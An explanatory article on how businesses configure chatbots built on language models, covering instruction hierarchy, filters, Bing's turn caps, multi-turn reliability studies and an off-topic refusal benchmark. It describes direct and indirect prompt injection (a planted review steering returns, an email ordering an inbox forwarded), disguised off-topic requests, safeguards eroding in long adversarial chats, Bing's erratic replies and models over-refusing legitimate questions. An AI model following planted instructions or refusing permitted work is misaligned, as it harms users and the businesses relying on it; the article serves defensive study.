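# How businesses configure embedded language models for safety, and how well it works

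## What a business controls when it builds on a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so most chatbots on shop websites, in office software and inside toys run on another company's model. The provider is the company that trains a model and sells access to it; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model and offers it to users. Deployers are also called integrators, developers or, at Anthropic, operators, and the EU's AI Act gives "deployer" a different meaning. The deployer's software sends text to the model and receives its answer through an interface called an API.

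A provider trains one model for everybody, so it can't know what a particular shop sells, which customers have logged in, or how long a chat should last. The business deploying the model knows these things and can act on them by capping conversation length, restricting topics, choosing the documents behind the answers, and withholding answers that fail a check. How much protection each control adds depends a good deal on where it sits in the handling of a request.

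### One question about a scratched table

Suppose a furniture shop has a support chatbot on its website. A customer who has already asked about delivery times types, "The oak table came with a scratch. Can I still send it back?"

The customer's message goes from her browser to a server, though not necessarily the shop's. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, the ready-made add-ons that many small sites use, and described two arrangements. In one, the website's own server contacts the provider, using an account the shop pays for. In the other, the message goes through the plugin company, which holds the account with the provider, gives the shop a dashboard for its settings and charges a fee.

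The server can run an input filter, which checks each message before it reaches the model and may block it. The filter can be a simple length limit or a classifier, a second model that scores text for things like threats or sexual content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends limiting the length of what users type, which helps against prompt injection (text that makes a model depart from the deployer's instructions), and offers deployers a free moderation service. It also suggests replacing the open text box with a menu where possible. The shop could let the customer pick her order and "arrived damaged" from a list, so that none of her own words reach the model. Filters can also over-block, which means rejecting legitimate requests. For example, a crude self-harm filter might block a product complaint from a customer who writes that she cut herself on a shelf bracket.

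Next the server assembles the request, which is much longer than the customer's two sentences. It begins with the system prompt, the deployer's instructions that the server sends with every request. Here the instructions are to answer questions about the company's products, deliveries and returns, to be polite, and never to promise a refund. The earlier turns follow, each made up of one user message and the model's reply.

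In the next step, retrieval, the software searches the shop's documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the request. Ideally, it finds the paragraph of the returns policy about damaged goods. The shop has to decide the retrieval scope, which is the set of documents the software may search for this user and this question. The scope should include the returns policy and presumably not the staff handbook, but whether to include customer reviews is harder to decide. Many shops never make this decision consciously, because the plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested come with scrapers that mostly collect all the visible text on a site, regardless of who wrote it. Some plugins skip the search and copy a whole source into the request.

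The request may also list tools, which are functions that the model can call, such as looking up an order or sending an email. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the model generates a message addressed to a named tool, the tool runs, and its result joins the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and the process repeats until it produces a message that ends its turn. In the shop, the model writes something like "look up order 48213", but only the shop's software accesses the order database. The shop can therefore check whether order 48213 belongs to the person in the chat before the software looks it up. Such checks matter more for tools whose effects nobody can undo.

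An output filter can block the model's answer before the customer sees it. The shop might block any reply that mentions a sum of money, for example. It could instead send the customer to the best-matching help article, which OpenAI notes can be safer than generating a reply. The industry calls input and output filters "guardrails".

Finally, Kaya and colleagues found that in most of the plugins with scrapers, the dashboard log shows the visitor's messages and the chatbot's answers but not the retrieved passages. If the bot gives the customer 90 days to return the table when the policy allows 30, the shop can't tell from such a log whether the model made the figure up or read it on a forgotten page from 2019.

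### Who remembers the conversation

Suppose the customer reads the answer and types, "And who pays for that?" Models usually keep no memory between calls, so the model can tell that she means the return of the table only if somebody resends the earlier turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the deployer sends the full history every time. OpenAI likewise calls each text request "independent and stateless".

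Someone therefore has to store the conversation. The shop or the plugin company can keep it on a server, or the model's provider can store it. OpenAI offers stored conversations, and saves individual responses for 30 days unless the deployer turns that off. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after the last request. Storing the conversation with the provider saves the deployer some work, but the model still processes the old text on each call, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

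A business can also keep the conversation history in the customer's browser, which sends it back with each new message. This is cheap but risky, because a visitor can edit what the browser sends and forge a conversation. The API alone doesn't prevent this. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using the model's own, and there are good reasons to do so.

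The model's lack of memory helps a careful deployer, because whoever assembles the conversation history decides what the model sees. The shop can drop old turns, start afresh when the customer changes the subject, or close the chat after twenty turns. That limit holds as long as the shop's server counts the turns.

### Why the shop's instructions outrank the customer's

The model receives all of this material as one long sequence of text. Each message carries a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool, to keep the parts distinct. Providers train their models to give some roles more authority than others.

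*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the application builder's. It compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. The paper proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above third-party content such as web pages.

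A model can't ignore everything below the top rank, because the customer's question is itself a lower-ranking instruction. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the model to distinguish lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones from those that conflict. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. A car-sales bot, for example, should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar. They also classed asking the car bot about the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes the flow of fluids, as conflicting. That question is harmless but off-topic,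 and it's debatable whether it conflicts with anything unless the deployer has ruled out off-topic questions.

OpenAI's current scheme has more levels. Its *Model Release Notes* list them in order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline, an order in place since September 2025. Root rules are fixed, while guidelines are defaults that even a hint from the context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. In October 2025, OpenAI added that a model may sometimes give a relevant tool result some authority if this fits what the user wants.

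OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system message" differently. In OpenAI's scheme, only OpenAI writes "system" messages, which it may add without the business knowing, and the business's own system prompt is sent as a "developer" message. With Anthropic's models, the business writes the system message itself. In both cases, the business's instructions take priority over its customer's. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has forbidden it to give away answers. If a pupil begs for the solution to an equation, the tutor should offer a first step instead.

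A model learns in training to rank instructions by their source, but it may not always follow that ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give the user's request so much weight that it overrides the system prompt. Part of the difficulty is that nothing in a piece of text marks it as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an office assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. The same incoming email can be plain information in one conversation and amount to a request for those details in another. The ranking also depends on labels, most of which the deployer's software attaches. If that software labels a stranger's text as "system", the model's training leads it to give that text the priority meant for the business's own instructions.

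### Asking and enforcing

A business can use the system prompt to ask the model to behave in a certain way, and it can use ordinary code in its own software to make something happen regardless of what the model writes. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the system prompt instructs the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and a few lines of code raise an error if the reply isn't A, B or C. The code is there because, according to the documentation, the instruction doesn't guarantee how the reply will begin.

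Most of the furniture shop's rules can take either form.

| What the shop wants | As an instruction | As code |
|---|---|---|
| Short chats | "Bring long conversations to a close." | The server counts turns and ends the chat after 20. |
| Privacy of orders | "Discuss only this customer's orders." | The order tool reads the customer's identity from her login and returns nobody else's data. |
| No large refunds | "Never offer more than £50." | The refund tool rejects any higher amount. |
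| Furniture only | "Politely decline other subjects." | A classifier screens each message, or a menu replaces free text. |

The controls in the right-hand column look better throughout, but they have gaps. Even if the refund tool blocks a £400 payout, the model can still write a message promising £400, which the customer will read and perhaps keep. The code runs the classifier on every message, and nothing a customer writes can stop it, but the classifier is itself a model and makes mistakes. Some things the shop cares about, such as tact with an angry customer, have no obvious form as code, so the shop has to ask the model for them.

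### What the provider fixes and what the defaults decide

The provider controls the training, including the ranking of roles and the refusals built into the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm, law-breaking, and attempts to undermine the ranking itself. A shop can change how chatty its bot is, for example, but can't make it explain how to build a bomb. According to the same document, OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the specification, which covers only the model and not the rest of the product.

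Providers also police accounts. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a deployer's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, the company returns errors and sends a warning. If the traffic continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the deployer's access to the model. In principle, the furniture shop could lose its chatbot because of one persistent visitor. To avoid this, the shop can attach an optional "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one customer, so that OpenAI can block that customer alone. OpenAI's blocks on individuals currently concern suspicious biology and chemistry requests. Account enforcement seems to be meant for dangerous uses like these, and it does not prevent ordinary errors such as a chatbot misquoting the returns policy.

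The deployer formally controls nearly everything else, but a middleman has often already chosen the settings. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, filters prompts and answers by default, with the threshold for hate and violence set at medium severity. When text exceeds a threshold, the request fails and Microsoft returns an error that names the category. Customers can reconfigure these filters and, for some models, turn content filtering off. Plugins also come with defaults. According to Kaya and colleagues, many commercial plugins supply a template for the system prompt, and the usual setting for randomness is at or near zero. A shop owner who clicks through the set-up screens has therefore accepted someone else's choices for most of the controls above, probably without knowing that these controls exist.

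### Error, attack and planted text

How well those settings work depends on what the shop is worried about. The most common worry is that a customer asks an honest question and gets a confident wrong answer because the model misreads the policy or retrieves an outdated one. OpenAI calls such cases "execution errors" and gives an incorrect medication dose as an example.

A curious or hostile user might try to make a furniture shop's bot do his homework, recite its system prompt or agree to sell a table for a pound. This is direct prompt injection, which Kaya and colleagues distinguish from jailbreaking, where the user attacks the provider's safeguards. The provider's refusals exist to stop dangerous requests. A request for Python code isn't dangerous, so the shop has to block such requests itself if it doesn't want to pay for them.

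In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants hostile instructions in a document that the model reads. The person in the chat is innocent and may be the victim. For example, someone might post a review of the oak table with instructions for assistants to send all returns through a certain link. If the scraper collects the review and retrieval adds it to the request, the model may pass the link on. Wallace and colleagues give a more harmful example, in which an email assistant opens a message with instructions to forward the entire inbox to the sender. Kaya and colleagues observe that planted text in the chatbot's document store can resurface in later conversations with innocent users.

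A control that works against one of these can be useless against another. A cap of 20 turns limits a persistent user but does nothing about text planted in a review, which needs only one turn. Excluding reviews from retrieval closes that route completely, but the bot can then no longer answer questions about whether buyers find the table sturdy. The identity check in the order tool is unusually useful because it works against both the hostile user and the planted text. Neither can change who has logged in, whatever the model has read. The check doesn't help with a misquoted returns policy. For that, the shop can, for example, keep the policy page current, show the customer the passage behind the answer, and have a member of staff confirm a return before anyone collects the table.

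## Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI was the provider and Microsoft the deployer. Within days, testers were posting strange transcripts. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes two of them. In one, the bot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. In the other, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and called the user who corrected it "confused, and rude".

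On 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, which did not require retraining the model. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats can "confuse the underlying chat model". According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Bing stopped replying at the session limit until the user clicked a broom icon, which started a new chat with an empty history.

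Microsoft had given more detail in an earlier post of the same name, about the first week of testing. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing became repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and copied the user's tone. The cap of five was a third of the length at which the company had noticed problems.

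Such a wide margin does little harm if few people want long chats. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. We can't tell from the second figure how many people would hit a limit of five turns. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports a more useful figure from a spokesperson, that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, 15 messages is about seven turns, so roughly one chat in ten ran past the new limit.

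Users asked for longer chats, and on 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. In the announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, the Bing team said that long sessions in "a handful of cases" had prompted the cap and that internal testing wouldn't typically turn up such sessions. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported limits of 20 and 200 by the end of March, and Microsoft later raised them to 30 and 300.

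The episode shows that a deployer can impose a hard limit within days of an incident and loosen it later. Whether the limit reduced bad replies is unknown, because Microsoft published no comparison of chats with and without it, though it had the means to make one. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the product's safety work, describes a system in which one model played the user and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations for harmful content. It also lists the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift" but gives no results for it. Microsoft was changing Bing daily and adding a choice of tones in the same weeks, so even a sharp fall in complaints after 17 February would have had several possible causes. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* reports that a Microsoft vice president credited steady engineering progress for that increase.

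### Why length might matter

A model may follow the deployer's instructions less reliably in long conversations, partly because they become a small share of the text it processes. Suppose the furniture shop's system prompt is 300 words long and each turn adds 200. The prompt is 60% of the text after one turn and about 3% after fifty. The model's training to prioritize the system prompt may not fully make up for this.

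Early mistakes can also carry forward. If the model wrongly assumed at turn 2 that the customer bought her table online, its later answers about deadlines and collection may rest on that assumption. A user can also steer a conversation in small steps, none of which looks alarming by itself. Tests of assistants told to keep to one topic have found that once a model has given in to a user, its later refusals can weaken.

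These mechanisms don't all imply that a shorter chat is safer. That depends on how the risk changes from turn to turn.

### The arithmetic of a turn limit

A person who sends a chatbot 50 messages in a day could send them in one long chat or in ten chats of five turns. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one failure that day is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, in both cases, because the number of replies is the same.

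If the risk of failure at each turn is instead 0.02% times the turn number, it rises from 0.02% at the first turn to 0.1% at the fifth and 1% at the fiftieth. The expected number of failures in a 50-turn chat is then 0.0002 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 0.0002 × 1,275 = 0.255. A five-turn chat has 0.0002 × 15 = 0.003, and ten of them have 0.03, so the cap removes almost 90% of the expected failures.

A third possibility is that the risk jumps after the first reply and then stays constant. For example, it might be 0.05% for the first reply and 0.1% for every later one.

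| Risk of failure per reply | Expected failures, one 50-turn chat | Expected failures, ten 5-turn chats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.02% × turn number | 0.255 | 0.030 |
| 0.05% at first, then 0.1% | 0.0495 | 0.045 |

For a fixed number of turns, a session cap helps only if risk rises with length, and it helps a lot only if risk keeps rising. It can also do harm, because the user may have to explain herself again in each new chat. If that takes one extra turn in each of the nine new chats, expected failures in the constant-risk case rise from 0.050 to 0.059. Bing's daily limit, by contrast, lowers expected failures in every row because it reduces the number of replies, but it also gives people less of the product.

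Under the second row's assumption, the average risk per reply is 0.06% in a full 5-turn chat and 0.31% in a full 30-turn one. This suggests that when Microsoft relaxed the cap, the average reply in a full chat would have become about five times as risky if the model hadn't improved in the meantime.

### What happens when information arrives in pieces

The best-known experiment on long conversations concerns ordinary mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a math problem. They cut each instruction into pieces, and a small model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and says only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants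 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

The researchers ran 15 models through more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting up the instructions was not itself the problem.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Setting the models' randomness to zero, a common setting in chatbot plugins, barely helped. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to the guess.

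A smaller side experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is more relevant to a turn limit, though. The researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models already did worse with two pieces, and spreading the information over more turns made little further difference, so a five-turn cap would leave nearly all of this problem in place. The two models did no worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, a task in which each part can be done separately. The problem seems to come more from information that changes the whole answer after the model has committed to one than from the length of the conversation.

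The models in that study are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, and all five did worse when the information came gradually. The models that did best with complete instructions didn't necessarily lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) added retrieval, which raised scores but didn't close the gap. Its strongest model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points on a 100-point measure of answer accuracy, with significant declines in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and question set. That loss is much smaller than 39%, although the tasks and the measure differ. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users change their minds midway.

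Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. If they are right, a shop's bot would do better to ask "Did you buy it online or in the showroom?" than to end the chat early. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would a complete one, and the models recovered 92–100% of their single-turn performance. A business that rents a model through an API usually has to wait for its provider to do similar training.

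### Whether safeguards wear down

The evidence on when the decline happens is more mixed for dangerous answers than for arithmetic errors.

Two medical studies found that answers got worse early in a conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients and scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, then roughly levelled off. A Llama model's score kept falling, to 38.8 by the fifth follow-up, though only 40 of the 238 conversations lasted that long. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,789 later produced an unsafe answer, and 1,565 did so at the second turn, too early for any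 tolerable turn limit to prevent.

Longer tests show a slower decline. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often models still held to something established earlier in a dialogue and extended a sample of 40 scenarios to 50 turns.

| Model | Turn 12 | Turn 20 | Turn 30 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
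| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54% | 47.5% | 40% | 32.5% |

GPT-5.4 lost about a third of a point per turn, a pattern that favours a cap. DeepSeek's decline amounts to two scenarios out of 40. A 20-turn limit would have come late for Gemini, which had already failed in nearly half the scenarios by turn 12. The right limit, if there is one, depends on the model, so a deployer that switches models should probably retest the limit.

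Models also become less safe under deliberate pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users repeated the same harmful request over conversations of about 100 messages, and the share of safe replies declined. The paper attributes this to sustained persistence and doesn't claim that the turn count alone was responsible. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of child safety, found that repeated follow-ups weakened several models' answers on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content, while answers to harmless questions mostly held steady. These findings support short sessions more strongly for a children's product than for a furniture shop, and testers have seen AI toys fail in long chats.

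In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens. But the admission is against its own interest, and the company can observe real conversations on a huge scale, while the experiments mostly use simulated users.

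Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in internal tests of long, difficult conversations had risen by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% rise could mean going from 20 safe responses in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 90.

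### What a restart loses and what it should keep

A cap removes useful context along with harmful context. The customer with the scratched table has to give her order number and describe the damage again, and perhaps repeat that she has already tried the helpline. The cutoff may also surprise her. Microsoft added a turn counter to Bing partly because users found it hard to predict when they would have to start over.

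Restarting can still improve the answers if the user carries over the right information. Laban and colleagues advise people whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Software could do this automatically at the turn limit. Letting the customer check the summary first would be wise, because any wrong guess in it would carry over into the new conversation.

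Less drastic fixes have helped less. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the user's earlier information with each new message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it reached with complete instructions. Dropping older text while keeping the chat open is another option. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, cutting the history from 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) to 10,000 raised one of Claude 4 Sonnet's scores from 42.0 to 47.8, compared with 76.1 when the model received a single complete request.

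Some set-ups cancel the limit's effect. When Microsoft raised Bing's cap to 30 turns, users could reopen chats that had hit the old limit and continue them with any confused passages still in the history. If a customer's browser stores the conversation history, the customer can also send deleted turns back.

The opposite and more serious problem is that a new chat also erases warning signs. Someone might write about wanting to die in one conversation and ask about the dose of a common painkiller in the next, where the question looks ordinary. OpenAI addresses this with what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes on earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In its tests across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. A deployer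 that enforces a strict cap and stores nothing can't see warning signs from earlier chats. It should at least make sure that the cap never cuts off a person in crisis with only an invitation to start a new topic.

### Reminders in place of limits

A product can also suggest a pause and leave the decision to the user. ChatGPT does this during very long sessions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction to any user they know is a minor. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law covers bots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but exempts those used only for customer service.

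According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Oregon has the same three-hour interval, while Washington requires hourly notices for minors but no suggestion of a break.

Break reminders make more sense as a measure against overuse than against failing safeguards, because they don't change the model's input. If a teenager dismisses the notice and keeps typing, the model receives the same long history as before, with whatever weakness has built up. At one turn a minute, three hours also allows 180 turns, well beyond the point at which most of the experiments stopped. The two-hour Bing sessions that Microsoft mentioned in its first week would have ended before any notice was due.

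California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). SB 243 applied its reminders only to users the operator knew to be minors. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the new law requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, so those protections may also apply to adults on a service that doesn't check ages.

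## A benchmark of assistants told to stay on one topic

In December 2023, a programmer named Chris White asked the chatbot on a California car dealer's website for a Python script, and the bot wrote one. White's screenshots went viral, and according to Futurism, other visitors soon got the bot to explain the Communist Manifesto and agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The dealer, Chevrolet of Watsonville, got the bot from Fullpath, which Gizmodo says sells "ChatGPT-powered" chatbots to dealerships across the country.

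White's request took one message, so a cap on turns wouldn't have stopped him. The dealer needed a bot that could recognize when a question was outside its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this when the system prompt gives them a single purpose.

### How the test works

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers, medical appointments and personnel questions. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist manipulation and what to say when it declines, and includes examples. They then asked every assistant three kinds of questions.

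All 21 assistants get the same 3,351 plain off-topic questions, which are multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and law. A Llama model made the disguised questions by rewriting each exam question to look as if it belonged to the assistant's field, while keeping the underlying question the same. Each assistant needs its own disguised set, so there are 70,371 disguised questions in English alone. Each assistant also gets 50 on-topic questions, which test for over-blocking. ChatGPT-5 wrote these, and three people checked that each was within the assistant's remit.

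For the furniture shop, a plain off-topic question might be "Which planet has the shortest day: Mars, Jupiter or Venus?" In the disguised version, a customer ordering a wardrobe for her son's room might say she wants a sticker on its door of the planet with the shortest day, and ask which of the three to choose. The benchmark counts an answer to either question as a failure, because both ask for the same information. But a human sales assistant who knew the answer would probably say "Jupiter", and few shops would mind. The on-topic set has no such borderline cases, because the researchers replaced any question that a checker judged off-topic. The test is therefore strict about disguised questions but rather lenient about over-blocking.

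A model's score is the harmonic mean of A, the percentage of on-topic questions it accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. The formula is 2 × A × R / (A + R). GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions and refused 98.38% of the plain off-topic ones and 63.35% of the disguised ones. Its R is (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.865, and its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.865 / (99.05 + 80.865) = 89.04.

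A harmonic mean is low when either of the two numbers is low. A bot that answers everything has an A of 100 and an R of 0, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. But R is itself an ordinary average across kinds of off-topic question, so a model can fail one kind almost completely and still get a middling score.

### Similar scores, different faults

These are the English results for the six closed models that Lei and colleagues tested, plus one open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

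| Model | Score | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% |
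| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.93 | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% |

The smaller, cheaper models did worse than the flagships, which matters because a shop has good reason to pick a cheap model for simple questions. Models with similar scores also behaved very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini scored less than three points apart, but GPT-4o mini refused more than one in three legitimate questions, while Flash-Lite refused one in thirty and answered most of the disguised exam questions. Flash-Lite is clearly the better choice unless the shop's customers go to a lot of trouble to trick it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the strangest results, since it answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps it classified the disguised questions as attempts at manipulation, which the system prompts warn about.

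A determined user may still get around the restrictions on even the best-scoring models. Lei and colleagues show another rewording that got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned scope. They withhold the details of the rewording.

Some of the variation comes from how the deployer writes the system prompt. The researchers cut their system prompts into eight parts and added the parts back one at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with only the first part, 85% with six parts, and 71% with all eight. As the prompt grew, Mistral (24B) went from refusing 7% of disguised questions to refusing 77%, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 91% to 72%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that longer prompts barely affect on-topic acceptance. A one-paragraph system prompt or a plugin's unedited template may therefore give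 much weaker results than those in the table.

Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, had large and inconsistent effects. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused 38% of plain off-topic questions, down from 97% with it off. The 30-billion-parameter version refused 93% of disguised questions, up from 24%.

### What newer models get wrong

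Providers have since replaced the models in the table with newer ones. The closest results for 2026 models come from a test of company rules in general; a topic limit is one kind of company rule. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the method of *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, an earlier set of 300 company policies, to generate 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in total. The test questions fall under several rules at once. For example, a food company might let its bot describe products but forbid personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about a lunch option, the bot should give the product facts without the medical advice.

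The five models in this comparison made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases when each question involved only one rule, and in 15.9% to 49.3% when they had to apply the same rules together. GPT-5.5 did best, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (18.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (27.0%) were among the better of the nine models in the full test. Some replies disclosed information the rules prohibited, while others withheld information the rules allowed.

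Liu and colleagues designed the questions to target weak points, so these percentages don't estimate how often a bot fails in ordinary use. Questions generated in simpler ways produced error rates of only 4% to 11% in two of the models. But exchanges that involve more than one rule are common. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots and went wrong about three times as often as the rest. Liu and colleagues also put 30 such questions to each of the live city chatbots in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong.

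Current models thus seem to have fairly little trouble recognizing a question that is plainly out of bounds, but they still have a lot of trouble answering only part of a question. Disguised requests may also remain a problem. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on rules for eight industries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of adversarial requests for things the company had banned.

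### After one lapse

Lei and colleagues also looked at what happens after a disguise has worked. They gave the personnel assistant a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation.

| Model | Plain refused, fresh chat | Plain refused, after a lapse | Disguised refused, fresh chat | Disguised refused, after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
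| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.60% | 52.99% | 68.92% | 2.79% |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.55% | 58.67% | 66.69% | 8.28% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.90% | 80.64% | 94.89% | 69.54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.66% | 99.06% | 74.16% | 23.28% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.86% | 99.27% | 92.92% | 29.17% |

After giving one off-topic answer, Llama-3.3 answered nearly half of the plain exam questions it had almost always refused before. Gemma and Mistral still refused the plain questions but became much easier to fool with disguised ones. The models probably treat their own off-topic answer in the conversation history as a precedent.

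These results all come from one assistant, the personnel version of Llama-3.3. In fresh chats it refused 69% of disguised questions, compared with 4% across all 21 assistants, so the refusal rates of most of the others had much less room to fall.

What an earlier turn contains affects refusals more than whether there is one. In a separate experiment with the bank assistant, the researchers asked ordinary banking questions before a plain off-topic one. Most models' refusal rates fell, but Gemma's and Mistral's fell by only a few points, and Qwen-3's stayed close to 99%.

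A deployer can therefore delete only the off-topic exchange from the history before the next call, rather than end the chat. With no record of the lapse, the model should resist off-topic requests as well as it did before. The deployer's software does need some way to detect the lapse.

### Reminders at the end of the message

Prompt-based reminders are the easiest remedy in the paper to apply. The deployer's software adds a short text to the end of each user message, so that it comes right before the model's reply. One version begins, "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt", and then instructs the model to respond appropriately. The other instructs the model to restate the question in its shortest form before responding, which removes the wording that disguises it.

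The system-prompt reminder raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.92 to 94.99. The model refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of on-topic ones. The restating version raised its score to 77.25. The closed models' scores rose less or fell.

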